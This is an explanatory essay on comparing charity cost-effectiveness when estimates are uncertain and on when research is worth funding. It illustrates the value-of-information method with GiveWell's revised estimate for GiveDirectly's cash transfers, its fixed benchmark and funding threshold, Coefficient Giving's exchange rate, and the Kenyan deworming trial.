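# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of giving options when all the estimates are uncertain, and when research is the better purchase

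## Comparing uncertain options, and what information is worth

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares ways of spending money by the good each one does per dollar. Health ministries use it to choose which treatments to pay for, and charity evaluators use it to choose which programmes to recommend to donors. Programmes do different kinds of good (one prevents deaths, another raises incomes), so the analyst converts their results into a common unit before ranking them. The estimates are seldom precise. They can be wrong by a factor of several, and for some programmes it is unclear whether the effect is good or bad. A donor can spend money on the programmes themselves or on research that would make the ranking more accurate. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can be used to compare these two options.

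### The terms

Suppose a household has $200 to spend on wasting less heat. Thick curtains have a cost-effectiveness of 2 kilowatt-hours saved per dollar. The household knows curtains well and compares every other option with them, so curtains are its benchmark. Insulating the loft saves 8 kilowatt-hours per dollar, so its multiple of the benchmark is 4x.

Sealing the window frames is harder to judge, because the saving depends on how badly the frames leak. Ten neighbours with similar houses sealed theirs and saved 2, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 20 kilowatt-hours per dollar. If the household has no reason to think its own windows are unusual, the expected value of sealing them is the average of those results, 10. The middle half of the results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, runs from about 6 to 14. This range is an uncertainty interval, and the household's own result is about as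 likely as not to fall inside it.

GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, works with the same quantities on a larger scale. Its unit of value is one year of doubled consumption (the goods and services a person uses) for somebody living on $2.15 a day. Its benchmark originally represented the estimated value of giving cash to poor households, but since November 2025 it has been fixed at about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $330 per unit. The funding threshold, the lowest multiple of the benchmark at which GiveWell will make a grant, is 6x, or about $55 per unit (GiveWell 2026). The threshold changes, partly with the amount of money GiveWell expects to have, and was 8x six months earlier (GiveWell 2025).

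GiveWell also attaches ranges to many of its inputs. *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, its review of a large cash-transfer programme, estimates that 85% of costs reach households as cash, with a range of 80% to 90%. Across that range, the programme's multiple moves from 3.0x to 3.4x. These ranges rest partly on judgement and run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the true value is meant to be as likely to fall outside a range as inside it. A reader who mistakes them for the 95% confidence intervals that trials report will think GiveWell is far surer than it is.

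### Choosing today

The household's figure for loft insulation is 8 kilowatt-hours per dollar. Suppose its interval is narrow, from 7 to 9, and so lies entirely within the interval for sealing windows, 6 to 14. A household that must spend its $200 today and wants the largest expected saving should still seal the windows, which it expects to save 2,000 kilowatt-hours, against 1,600 for the loft. If it tosses a coin instead, it expects to save 1,800 and gives up 200. The overlap does mean that sealing may turn out to be the worse buy. Of the ten neighbours, four would have done better with loft insulation, by a total of 14 kilowatt-hours per dollar, but five would have done worse with it, by a total of 34, which is why the average favours sealing.

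Health economists apply the same rule to treatments. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) write in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a guide from a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, that a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who cares only about the average result, should take the option with the highest expected payoff however uncertain it is. In their worked example, a doctor chooses among treatments X, Y and Z, and Y has the highest mean benefit, 13 units of health. Y is the right choice on the present evidence, even though there is a 60% chance that X or Z is better.

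The probability that an option is the best one is therefore a poor guide to whether to fund it. An option with a 60% chance of doing 11 units of good per dollar and a 40% chance of doing nothing will beat a certain 10 units 60% of the time, but its mean is only 6.6. Some rankings use such probabilities. To deal with overlapping intervals, Baltussen, Hutubessy and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, work from the World Health Organization, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random and records the range of results. They used the results to build a "stochastic league table", which gives the probability that each programme belongs in the best package for a given budget. Schmitt, Ochalek and colleagues (2021), in *Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation*, object that such rankings don't tell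 policymakers how to respond to the uncertainty, including whether to pay for research.

Ranking by the mean assumes that the donor is risk-neutral, valuing each unit of good equally whether it comes steadily or in a rare large success. That is reasonable for a donor who funds many programmes, because good and bad luck average out, but less clearly so for a single high-stakes bet. Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that some economists reject risk-neutrality even for a decision-maker acting for a whole population.

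The rule also requires the actual mean, but analysts often enter their best guess for each input and use the result instead. Suppose a programme does 6 units of good per person, and reaching a person costs either $1 or $3 with equal chance. At the average cost of $2, the programme seems to do 3 units per dollar. It actually does either 6 or 2, so the mean is 4. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap in a model of air pollution. With central values for all the inputs, halving traffic emissions would prevent 329 strokes a year, but averaging over the uncertainty raised the figure to 375. GiveWell also calculates from best guesses, but its expected values moved only slightly when Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao rebuilt its spreadsheets with a probability distribution for each input.

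GiveWell does not rank strictly by its cost-effectiveness estimates. It considers them "extremely rough", uses them mainly to judge whether a programme clears the threshold, and gives weight to other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when two estimates are close. This can be consistent with ranking by expected value, because a track record is evidence about how much good the next grant will do. A spreadsheet figure that leaves it out is only a preliminary estimate of the expected value a donor should rank by.

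### The value of finding out

The width of an interval has not affected the choice so far, but it matters when the donor can delay choosing and learn something first. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of someone who will buy a coffee every working day for a year and has five coffee shops near the office. This person benefits from spending some time and money trying all five. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after such a test instead of before it.

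Suppose option A does 10 units of good per dollar for certain, while option B does either 2 or 16 with equal chance, for a mean of 9. A donor who must choose now gives to A and gets 10. If research could reveal B's true value first, the donor would switch to B when it is worth 16 and stay with A when B is worth 2. The donor would then get an average of 13 instead of 10, so the information is worth 3 units for every dollar the donor goes on to give.

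The money for research comes out of the same budget, which limits how much it is worth paying. With $1 million and no research, the donor does 10 million units of good. If research costs $230,000, the remaining $770,000 does 13 units per dollar, or just over 10 million, so the donor barely breaks even. In general, research can take up at most the gain divided by the informed value before it stops being worthwhile, which here is 3/13, or 23% of the budget. Nolan and colleagues call this fraction the "cost ratio".

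Studying B can make sense even though it is the worse option on present evidence, because A's value is already known and only a surprisingly good result for B could change where the money goes. If B turns out to be poor, the donor has lost only the cost of the research. When the uncertain programme is the one ranked first, a bad result is the useful one, because it lets the donor move the money elsewhere. GiveWell says of its own research grants that a disappointing result can still be useful.

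Now let A be uncertain as well, as it is for a donor whose benchmark is itself an estimate. Suppose A is worth either 0 or 20 with equal chance, independently of B. Its mean is still 10, so a donor who must choose today still picks it. There are four equally likely cases. With perfect information, the donor gives to B if A is 0 and gets 2 or 16, and gives to A if A is 20 and gets 20 whatever B is worth. The average of 2, 16, 20 and 20 is 14.5. The gain from perfect information rises to 4.5, so research could be worth at most 4.5/14.5, or 31% of the budget.

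Suppose instead that A is worth 5 or 15. Choosing the better option in each of the four cases gives 5, 16, 15 and 16, which average 13, the same as when A was certain. Both possible values of A lie between 2 and 16, so once the donor knows B, A's true value makes no difference to the choice. A wider interval adds to the value of perfect information only if it can change which option is better. The table gives the donor's expected good per dollar in each situation, with B worth 2 or 16 throughout.

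| Value of A | Donor learns nothing | Donor learns only A | Donor learns only B | Donor learns both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 0 or 20 | 10 | 14.5 | 13 | 14.5 |
| 5 or 15 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

When A is 0 or 20, learning A alone gains 4.5, and learning B as well adds nothing. Learning B alone gains 3. The value of having both pieces of information is therefore not the sum of their separate values, so Fenwick and colleagues advise analysts to value inputs as a group when one study would inform several of them.

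For any number of options, with uncertain values X₁, X₂ and so on per dollar, the formula is:

value of perfect information = E[max(X₁, X₂, …)] − max(E[X₁], E[X₂], …)

E stands for the expected value. The left-hand term is the average result for a donor who sees the true values before choosing the best option. The right-hand term is the average result for a donor who must choose without seeing them and picks the option with the best average. The difference is never negative, because in every case the best option is at least as good as the one picked in advance. To calculate it, an analyst draws a random value for every option, notes the highest, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then averages the highest values and subtracts the best single option's average. In the example from Fenwick and colleagues, a doctor who knew the true effects of treatments X, Y and Z would achieve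 an average of 15 units of health per patient, while choosing Y without that knowledge achieves 13, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient.

Analysts commonly use three versions of the calculation. The value of perfect information is the gain from learning every uncertain quantity exactly, and it is an upper limit on the value of any research for that decision. The value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one quantity, or one group of quantities, exactly. The value of sample information is the gain from a particular study of a given size and design, which reduces the uncertainty without eliminating it.

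An uncertain benchmark can also mislead a donor who isn't considering research. Suppose the benchmark, A, is worth 5 or 15, with a mean of 10, and B has a mean of 9, which is nine-tenths of A's. A donor might instead work out B's multiple in each case and then average the multiples. B averages 1.8x when A is 5 and 0.6x when A is 15, so the average multiple is 1.2x. This makes B look better than the benchmark, although a dollar given to B does less good on average. A donor can avoid this error by comparing programmes in units of good per dollar and dividing by a single fixed number at the end, as GiveWell now does with its 0.003.

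### When research pays

Real studies cost money, take years and leave some doubt. A study is worth funding only if its result could change the decision, enough money depends on that decision, the study can settle the question, and the answer comes in time.

Much of the uncertainty in estimates doesn't affect any decision. Schmitt and colleagues studied 21 health programmes that Malawi had considered for its package of free care. They measured each by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) it would avert, minus those the same money would avert elsewhere in the health system. The estimates for treating new cases of tuberculosis varied widely, but even the pessimistic end was a net 1.1 million DALYs averted over 20 years. Malawi should therefore pay for the treatment whatever a further study might find, so the study would be worth nothing.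 Only eight of the 21 decisions were in doubt, and research could bring large health gains for three of those: male circumcision, community care for malnourished children, and preventive tuberculosis drugs for people with HIV.

The same reasoning can be pushed too far. The blog post *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates what it would be worth to know the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, the charity whose cash transfers were then GiveWell's benchmark. The alternatives were charities that GiveWell rated at 10 or more times the benchmark. In the post's model, cash had almost no chance of overtaking them, so the information would be worth buying only if the money at stake were 7 trillion times its cost. A reader fairly commented that the post confused confidence within a model with confidence that the model is right. GiveWell has since raised its estimate for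 GiveDirectly's programme to three or four times the benchmark. That is still below GiveWell's threshold, so the ranking has held up, but odds of trillions to one were not justified.

Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, suggest finding the "trigger" value at which the decision would flip as a quick check. In their illustration, an estimated 10% of patients respond to a treatment, though the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 19%. The programme averts 1,868 DALYs on average, and its cost of $450,000 would avert 1,500 if spent elsewhere. Below a response rate of about 7%, the programme does more harm than good because it displaces care that would avert more DALYs. A study that settled the response rate would sometimes prevent funding the programme by mistake, but the likely losses are small, so it would save only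 59 DALYs on average. That justifies spending at most $17,800 on the study, despite the wide uncertainty about the response rate.

The amount of money that follows the decision matters just as much. A tour of a city's coffee shops is useful to someone who will buy coffee there for a year but not to a weekend visitor, even if both know equally little about the shops. For treatments X, Y and Z, perfect information would gain 2 units of health per patient. At $50,000 per unit, that is worth $1 million if ten patients will ever face the choice. Fenwick and colleagues suppose 100 patients a year for five years and arrive at $47 million. The result depends heavily on how long the decision will stay relevant, and they complain that published studies commonly assume periods of one year and then 10 to 20 years without clear justification. GiveWell's own calculation for research grants, which Brown,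 Salisbury and Ball (2025) describe, also depends on how much later funding a study could redirect. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*, it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million together, specifically to gain information for future decisions.

The value of a study depends on how reliably it can settle the question. In the earlier example, option A is worth 10 for certain. Suppose a trial of option B gives the right verdict three times in four. After a favourable verdict, there is a three-in-four chance that B is worth 16, which raises its mean to 12.5, so the donor switches to B. After an unfavourable verdict, the donor stays with A. Both verdicts are equally likely, so the average is 11.25, and the most the trial could be worth is 11% of the budget, compared with 23% for a trial that is always right. If the trial is right only 55% of the time, a favourable verdict raises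 B's mean to 9.7, still below 10. The donor would give to A whatever the result, so the trial is worthless even though it gives some information about B.

Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that no calculation of this kind can allow for a possibility that nobody has thought of. They also warn analysts against leaving an input at a single value for convenience when little is known about it. This treats the input as certain, when such inputs need the widest ranges.

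Delaying a programme to study it first can do more harm than good. Woods and colleagues examined a plan to let people in Malawi test themselves for HIV. On existing evidence, they expected the programme to avert about 108,000 net DALYs, with a one-in-three chance that learning how many new cases it would diagnose would show it was not worth its cost. A study of that question would take three years. If the programme ran in the meantime, the study would avert about 12,000 more DALYs. If the programme waited for the result, the country would end up about 20,000 DALYs worse off than if it had gone ahead without a study, because it would lose more health during three years without testing than it would gain from the better decision. A study of the programme's costs would take only one year and would avert about 67,000 DALYs whether the programme waited or not. Waiting for that result may therefore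 be attractive if setting up the programme has large costs that could not be recovered later.

These results depend on the assumption by Woods and colleagues that $500 spent on other HIV care would avert one DALY. When they instead used $138 per DALY, an estimate for Malawi's health spending in general, the money did more good elsewhere than in self-testing, even on optimistic assumptions about self-testing, so neither study had any value.

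## Cash transfers: the benchmark whose own value was revised

GiveDirectly is a charity that gives money to poor households, mostly in Africa, to spend as they like. GiveWell ranked it second among its recommended charities in 2012. Critics called cash transfers unproven because no research linked them to the kind of health gains that the other recommended programmes produce, and some expected recipients to waste the money. GiveWell's *The case for cash* (2012) answers that cash faces a lower burden of proof than other programmes, and that researchers had nonetheless studied it more than any other non-health programme GiveWell knew of.

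By November 2015 GiveWell was using cash as the baseline of its cost-effectiveness analysis. GiveDirectly (2015) welcomed this and compared cash to an index fund, the cheap investment that a fund manager has to beat to justify a fee. An aid programme should likewise do more for poor people with a dollar than they could do with it themselves. In the version of the benchmark it used until 2025, GiveWell valued cash at 0.003355 units per dollar, or about $300 for a year of doubled consumption, and called that 1x.

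Cash also served as the bar for grants at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker that began inside GiveWell and was then called Open Philanthropy. It scored a dollar given to an average American as 1x. Average American income was about 100 times that of a GiveDirectly recipient, so cash to those recipients scored about 100x. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains that cash could absorb very large sums for decades, so in 2015 Open Philanthropy decided not to make grants that would do less good per dollar than cash. By 2019 GiveWell had found more programmes at 5 to 15 times the value of cash than its donors were funding, and Open Philanthropy raised its bar to roughly 1,000x.

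Cash was therefore GiveWell's unit of measurement and, for a few years, Open Philanthropy's fallback for money it could not spend better. An error in the estimated value of cash changes every programme's estimate by the same proportion when cash is the unit, but it can send money to the wrong place when cash is the fallback.

### The new estimate, piece by piece

In November 2024 GiveWell raised its cost-effectiveness estimate for GiveDirectly's main programme, which typically gives every household in a chosen village a single payment of about $1,000 by mobile phone. The new estimates averaged 3.3 times the old figure, ranging from 2.6 times in Kenya to 3.8 times in Malawi, where recipients are poorer. The programme had not changed, as GiveWell notes in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers*. But GiveWell had not formally reviewed the evidence since 2019.

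Rwanda, also at 3.3x, is in the middle of the five countries and illustrates how the estimate works. Of a $1 million donation, $850,000 reaches 773 households with 3,323 members. In dollars adjusted for local prices, the average member consumes $533 a year and receives $715. GiveWell assumes that people spend 57% of the money in the first year, which raises their consumption by $407, or 76%. It scores this by multiplying the natural logarithm of 1.76 by 1.44, so that a doubling scores 1 and a 76% rise scores 0.82. For all 3,323 people, the first year is worth 2,723 units. The gain is much smaller in the second year, when GiveWell assumes people spend 40% of what they had saved or invested, and it then shrinks by a fifth each year. Years two to ten together are worth 134% as much as the first. GiveWell subtracts 10% because better-off households tend to gain more, which leaves 5,736 units,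 or 1.7x.

Recipients' gains account for about half of the new total. GiveWell's estimate of them rose because it no longer assumes that recipients in every country consume as much as Kenyans, or that most of the gain vanishes after the first year. The rest of the total comes from benefits to neighbours (3,630 units), fewer deaths (837) and smaller effects (818). The table gives GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile ranges for Rwanda, and the multiple that results from varying each input across its range while holding the others fixed.

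| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Programme's multiple across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption before the transfer | $533 | $453 to $613 | 3.7x to 3.0x |
| Rise in consumption in year 1 | 76% | 65% to 88% | 3.0x to 3.6x |
| Gains in years 2 to 10, relative to year 1 | 134% | 80% to 188% | 2.6x to 4.0x |
| Value of doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.6x to 4.0x |
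| Gains to neighbours | 3,630 units | 338 to 5,673 units | 2.3x to 3.9x |
| Fewer deaths | 837 units | 431 to 1,273 units | 3.2x to 3.4x |
| All inputs together | 3.3x | | 2.0x to 4.1x |

It is unclear how long the gains last. In Uganda, people who had received a lump sum of about $400 were consuming more than others after two and four years, but the difference had disappeared after nine. In an unpublished follow-up of a GiveDirectly experiment in Kenya, however, recipients were still consuming 12% more than households in distant villages five to seven years after the payments, almost the same gap as in the second year. GiveWell's estimate for Rwanda would rise to 4.8x if it took this result at face value, but it gives the result little weight until other researchers have examined it.

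Gains to neighbours changed the estimate most and are also its least certain part. GiveWell used to subtract 5% on the assumption that people living near recipients ended up slightly worse off. It changed its mind because of the same Kenyan experiment, which the economist Dennis Egger and colleagues published in 2022. They gave cash to about 10,500 households, randomly choosing which villages received it and how many villages in each area did, so that they could compare households close to a lot of new cash with households far from any. About 19 months later, recipients and neighbours who had received nothing were both consuming 13% more than the distant households. There were about four such neighbouring households for every recipient household, so most of the gain went to them.

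Egger and colleagues calculated that each dollar of cash produced $2.50 of local economic activity, while prices rose by only 0.1%. They attribute this to idle capacity. A village miller who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without hiring anyone or charging more. In a later survey of the same area, shopkeepers spent only half their time on productive work.

GiveWell had seen early results from this experiment years before and found no large gain to neighbours. The early analysis sorted households by whether they lived in an area where many villages received cash. The published analysis measured how much cash had arrived within two kilometres of each household's village, and it found a large gain. A co-founder of GiveDirectly co-wrote the paper, but the researchers registered their plan before analysing the data, and a reanalysis that GiveWell paid for found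 no major problems.

GiveWell still discounts the result steeply. It counts the recipients' own gains, about 30% of the $2.50, elsewhere, which leaves $1.75. It multiplies this by 60% because the estimate is imprecise and surprisingly large, and because other trials found either no gain to neighbours or small losses. It then multiplies by 75% because Rwandan villages differ from the study area, and by 80% because shop owners and other better-off people probably capture more of the new business. GiveWell therefore estimates that neighbours together gain 63% as much as recipients. All three discounts are judgements. Egger told GiveWell that its adjustments were reasonable but leaned conservative, while Berk Ozler, another economist it consulted, thought some of them were slightly generous.

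The resulting range for neighbours' gains runs from almost nothing to about as much as recipients get. This range and the one for the whole programme both extend further below their best guesses than above them, so a donor who ranks by expected value has reason to suspect that the average is a little below 3.3x.

The effect on child deaths looks more dramatic but adds less to the total. Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) followed up the Kenyan households and found 45% fewer deaths among recipients' children under five during the roughly two years of payments. GiveWell halves this figure because, at face value, it would put these children's death rate a third below the Kenyan average, although their families were poorer than average. Nobody has a clear account of how cash could achieve that. Half the effect would avert about five child deaths in Rwanda per $1 million. GiveWell adds half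 as much value again for adults.

Even the full effect on child mortality would raise the Kenyan estimate only from 2.6x to 2.9x, because GiveDirectly spends about $1,200 on each household and many households have no small children. In GiveWell's illustration, which takes the effect at face value, cash transfers would avert about one child death for every $100,000, while its top charities avert a death for $3,000 to $5,500.

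### Why no grants moved

When GiveWell published the new estimate, its funding threshold was 8x for its top charities and 10x for other programmes. It judged that the programmes it was funding were at least twice as cost-effective as cash under the new estimate, and it did not change its list of top charities or its grants.

The gap was narrower than the interval of 2.0x to 4.1x suggests. GiveWell reports that cash would reach 4x to 6x if it took either the published result for neighbours or the unpublished long-run result alone at face value. Because GiveWell sets the neighbours' gains as a fixed share of the recipients' gains, the two increases multiply. Entering both in the Rwandan figures gives roughly 8x, which was the threshold for top charities. Both results come from one experiment, so evidence that the experiment is sound would make both more likely to be right.

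A comparison is also fair only if it counts the same benefits on both sides. A reader asked why GiveWell counted gains to neighbours for cash but not for vaccination, which also leaves people with more to spend. GiveWell's Chandler Brotak replied that the organisation hoped to study this but expected smaller effects, because cash gives whole villages a large sum almost at once, while the extra income from better health is smaller and more spread out. If health programmes have such effects, leaving them out makes cash look closer to the threshold than it is.

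### A fixed benchmark and a lower threshold

GiveWell had defined 1x as the value of GiveDirectly's transfers, so after the revision it could have reset 1x to the new value. A programme at 10x would then have been at about 3x, and the 8x threshold would have become 2.4x. This would not have changed how much good any programme did or which grants GiveWell made. On either scale, the threshold amounts to a year of doubled consumption for every $37.

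One of the ranges in the table contains a similar relabelling. When GiveWell varies the value of doubling somebody's consumption from 0.8 to 1.2, the multiple for cash moves from 2.6x to 4.0x. But the benchmark is also a quantity of consumption, so a donor who values consumption more highly should raise the value of both cash and the benchmark. The higher value does change how cash compares with programmes that mainly prevent deaths. GiveWell counts a child's death averted as 116 doublings, and a donor who values each doubling at 1.2 instead of 1 would count it as 97.

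GiveWell kept the old number for a year, then stopped tying its benchmark to GiveDirectly. The fixed benchmark it adopted in November 2025 counts only the rise in the recipient's own consumption and leaves out any effect on health, deaths or the local economy (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell chose this definition partly because the result is close to the old figure, so old and new multiples are comparable. Further research on GiveDirectly will not change the benchmark.

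GiveDirectly's programme is now rated at 3x to 4x on the same scale as other programmes, so the old multiples no longer show how a programme compares with real cash transfers. Before the revision, a programme at 3x looked three times as good as giving money to GiveDirectly, but on the new estimate it is slightly worse.

A new threshold, unlike a new scale, changes which programmes get money. GiveWell tries to set the threshold so that it can fund everything it finds above that level. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that lowering the threshold from 8x to 6x may add about $90 million of grants in the year.

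### Converting between two funders' units

Coefficient Giving still measures its grants against the value of a dollar to a well-off American. A grant at 1,000x does as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the programmes that GiveWell recommends, so it needs an exchange rate between the two scales. It revised that rate in 2025, which raised its estimate of the value of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%.

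Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes the two changes behind this. The larger one came from researchers at each organisation assessing a sample of the other's grants. Their estimates for GiveWell's grants were close, with Coefficient Giving's on average 1.11 times as high. Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about three times in 2025. Many of these grants are bets on research or policy change, and GiveWell is more sceptical that they will pay off. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and raised its correction from 1.18 to 1.6.

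The other change concerns health. Relative to gains in income, Coefficient Giving values gains in health 25% more than GiveWell does. It had assumed that health made up half the benefits of GiveWell's grants, and a review of a sample put the share at 77%. That raises the average mark-up from 12.5% to about 19%. The two changes together give:

(1.6 × 1.19) / (1.18 × 1.125) ≈ 1.44

At the new rate, 9x on GiveWell's scale equals about 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's, which was Coefficient Giving's bar for 2026. At the old rate, 9x would have equalled only about 1,400x, and GiveWell's last grants would have looked clearly worse than Coefficient Giving's own. GiveWell divides the value of each of its programmes by the same benchmark, so an error in the benchmark cancels out when it compares two of them. An error in the exchange rate would distort Coefficient Giving's comparisons, because it applies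 the rate to GiveWell's programmes but not to its own. Coefficient Giving gave the revision as one of its main reasons for committing $175 million.

The rate rests on small samples and an unresolved disagreement. Coefficient Giving warns against taking the estimates literally, and GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons because figures for speculative work depend on assumptions that are very hard to estimate.

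Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more money to be available in future. It also halved its bar to about 1,000x, or 4.5x in GiveWell's units (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That conversion assumes mostly medical programmes. Because the benefits of cash are mostly income, the same arithmetic puts the bar for cash a little above 5x. GiveWell's estimate for Malawi, 3.8x, is not far below that.

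### Averaging the multiples

When the value of cash is uncertain, averaging a programme's multiples of cash can overstate how good the programme is, as it did for option B earlier. Suppose a programme does 10 units of good per dollar for certain, and cash does either 1 or 4 with equal chance. The programme is either 10 or 2.5 times as good as cash, so the mean of the ratios is 6.25x. Cash does 2.5 units on average, so the ratio of the means is 4x.

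A donor should use 4x, because the choice is between 10 units of good per dollar in the programme and an average of 2.5 as cash. The 6.25x figure is the average of two ratios, 10x if cash is worth 1 unit per dollar and 2.5x if it is worth 4. These ratios are in different units, because "1x cash" stands for four times as much good in the second case.

Averaging the ratios can put two programmes in the wrong order. Suppose a second programme always does five times as much good as cash, perhaps because it also raises incomes and its value depends on the same unknowns. It does either 5 or 20 units of good, for a mean of 12.5, which beats the first programme's 10. But its ratio to cash is 5x in both cases, while the first programme's ratios average 6.25x, so a donor who ranks by the average ratio would fund the worse programme. Dividing each programme's mean by the mean for cash gives the right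 order, with 5x for the second programme and 4x for the first.

Average cost per unit misleads in a similar way. In 2022 Sam Nolan rebuilt GiveWell's model of cash transfers with ranges for its inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports a mean cost of $468.93 to double one person's consumption for a year, with a 95% interval from $130.56 to $1,185.44. A donor with a fixed budget needs the mean number of doublings per dollar, which gives more weight to cases where doublings are cheap. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), that mean corresponds to about $340 per doubling. The same evidence then makes cash look almost 40% better than the mean cost implies.

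### What it was worth to know the value of cash

Nolan used the same model for *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, which found that learning the true value of cash would do almost nothing to improve GiveWell's choice of charities. The revision supported this finding, because even a threefold error did not raise cash above programmes at about 10x.

The model's odds of trillions to one were too long because its ranges were too narrow. A 3.3-fold improvement would cut Nolan's mean cost to about $142 per doubling. This is close to the low end of the interval, and the cost should have only a one in forty chance of falling below that end. Much of the improvement came from gains to neighbours, but GiveWell's model at the time included a small loss for them. Nolan put ranges on that model's inputs, and no plausible range around a small loss would have included a gain more than half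 as large as the recipients' own.

The value of information about cash also depends on the threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that cash is really worth 8x, and that otherwise it is below 6x. If the threshold is 10x, donors wouldn't fund cash even at 8x, so learning its true value is worth nothing. If the threshold is 6x, learning it would give donors a 5% chance of getting 8x instead of 6x, an average gain of 0.1x per dollar. They could then spend up to 0.1/6.1 of the budget on research and still break even, or about $1.6 million for every $100 million that could move to cash. The threshold is now close enough to the value of cash that GiveWell is paying for pilots of new forms of cash transfer. *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (GiveWell, 2026) describes them.

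The revision would have mattered immediately to a funder whose fallback is cash. Open Philanthropy compiled rough estimates for 33 of its grants, worth $73 million in total. All 33 reached the old bar of 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x. If cash had still been the bar in 2024, the new estimate would have raised it to roughly 300x, and any grant between 100x and 300x would have done less good than giving the money to GiveDirectly.

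The bar of 1,000x needed no such correction. Open Philanthropy had reached it by multiplying 100x for cash by GiveWell's multiples of 5 to 15, which were relative to the old value of cash. Using the new value in the same calculation would have tripled the bar, although GiveWell's estimates for the programmes that set it had not changed.

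## Deworming: a high estimate from weak evidence

GiveWell rates cash transfers fairly low, though researchers have tested them many times. By contrast, for nearly a decade it listed deworming charities among the best places to give, mainly because one experiment in Kenya found large gains in adult income. GiveWell has directed more than $163 million to deworming charities since 2010, according to *A can of worms*, a review by the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing.

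Intestinal worms infect about one person in five worldwide and can cause anaemia and stunted growth. The drugs are safe and cost less than $1 per child per year. Testing a child costs far more than treating one, so health workers usually treat whole schools, including children without worms. The average gain in health is small, so deworming looks like a bargain only if it also makes children more productive as adults.

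### The trial and its follow-ups

In 1998 a nonprofit began giving out deworming drugs in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya, through 75 primary schools with more than 32,000 pupils. Over 90% of the children had worms, and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections. The organisers listed the schools by area and then by size, and put every third school in the same group, making three groups of 25. The first group started treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001. Researchers compare the first two groups with the third, whose pupils could expect 2.4 fewer years of treatment on average.

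Absenteeism in the treated schools fell by a quarter in the first two years. Infections also fell among their untreated pupils and in other schools up to four kilometres away, because fewer worms were spreading. The control schools therefore benefited too, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

The researchers have tracked a random sample of about 7,500 of the pupils since 2003, including those who left the district or the country. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reports that they interviewed 84% of those still alive about 20 years after treatment. The table shows the differences between the treated and control groups. Consumption is averaged over the 15- and 20-year surveys, and earnings over the 10-, 15- and 20-year surveys.

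| Group | Consumption per household member | Individual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +14% | +7% |
| Men | +20% | +7% |
| Women | +5% | +6% |
| Over 12 in 1998 | +46% | +22% |
| 12 or younger in 1998 | −8% | −6% |

If deworming did nothing, chance would produce a consumption gap of at least 14% about 6% of the time, and an earnings gap of at least 7% about 30% of the time. The whole gain comes from the older pupils. Hamory and colleagues suggest that this is partly because deworming kept older pupils in school for 0.45 years longer and hardly changed the schooling of younger ones. But women gained less money than men despite gaining more schooling, and the researchers found no difference in worm infections that would explain why the effects varied by age or sex. One of the researchers, Michael Kremer, used to sit on the board of a deworming charity.

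GiveWell combines the earnings and consumption results from all the surveys into one figure, a rise of 0.109 in the logarithm of income. It describes this as a gain of about 10%.

The latest findings concern the participants' own children. Walker, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, found that 59 in every 1,000 children of treated participants died before the age of five, compared with 76 in the control group. Treated participants had their first child later, and the women among them were more likely to give birth in a clinic. An updated analysis under the same title, by Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026), again finds 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, with a standard error of 7. It also uses a second random assignment, in which half of the treated schools started charging parents part of the cost in 2001. The share of pupils taking the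 drugs fell from 75% to 18% in those schools, and deaths among the children of their former pupils were 15 per 1,000 higher. Lane (2024), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reports that two reviewers found the earlier version generally credible but raised some concerns.

### What the critics dispute

Part of the disagreement is about the short-run effects of mass treatment. Several Cochrane and Campbell reviews, which pool medical and social trials, found no average effect on nutrition or schooling. Another group pooled more studies and found that treated children gained weight. The two sides' estimates have since converged, according to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article on school health. The latest Cochrane review estimates a gain of 0.11 kg (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24), and the other group's review estimates 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). The Cochrane interval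 just includes zero and the other just excludes it, so the two sides now disagree mostly about whether to count this small effect as real.

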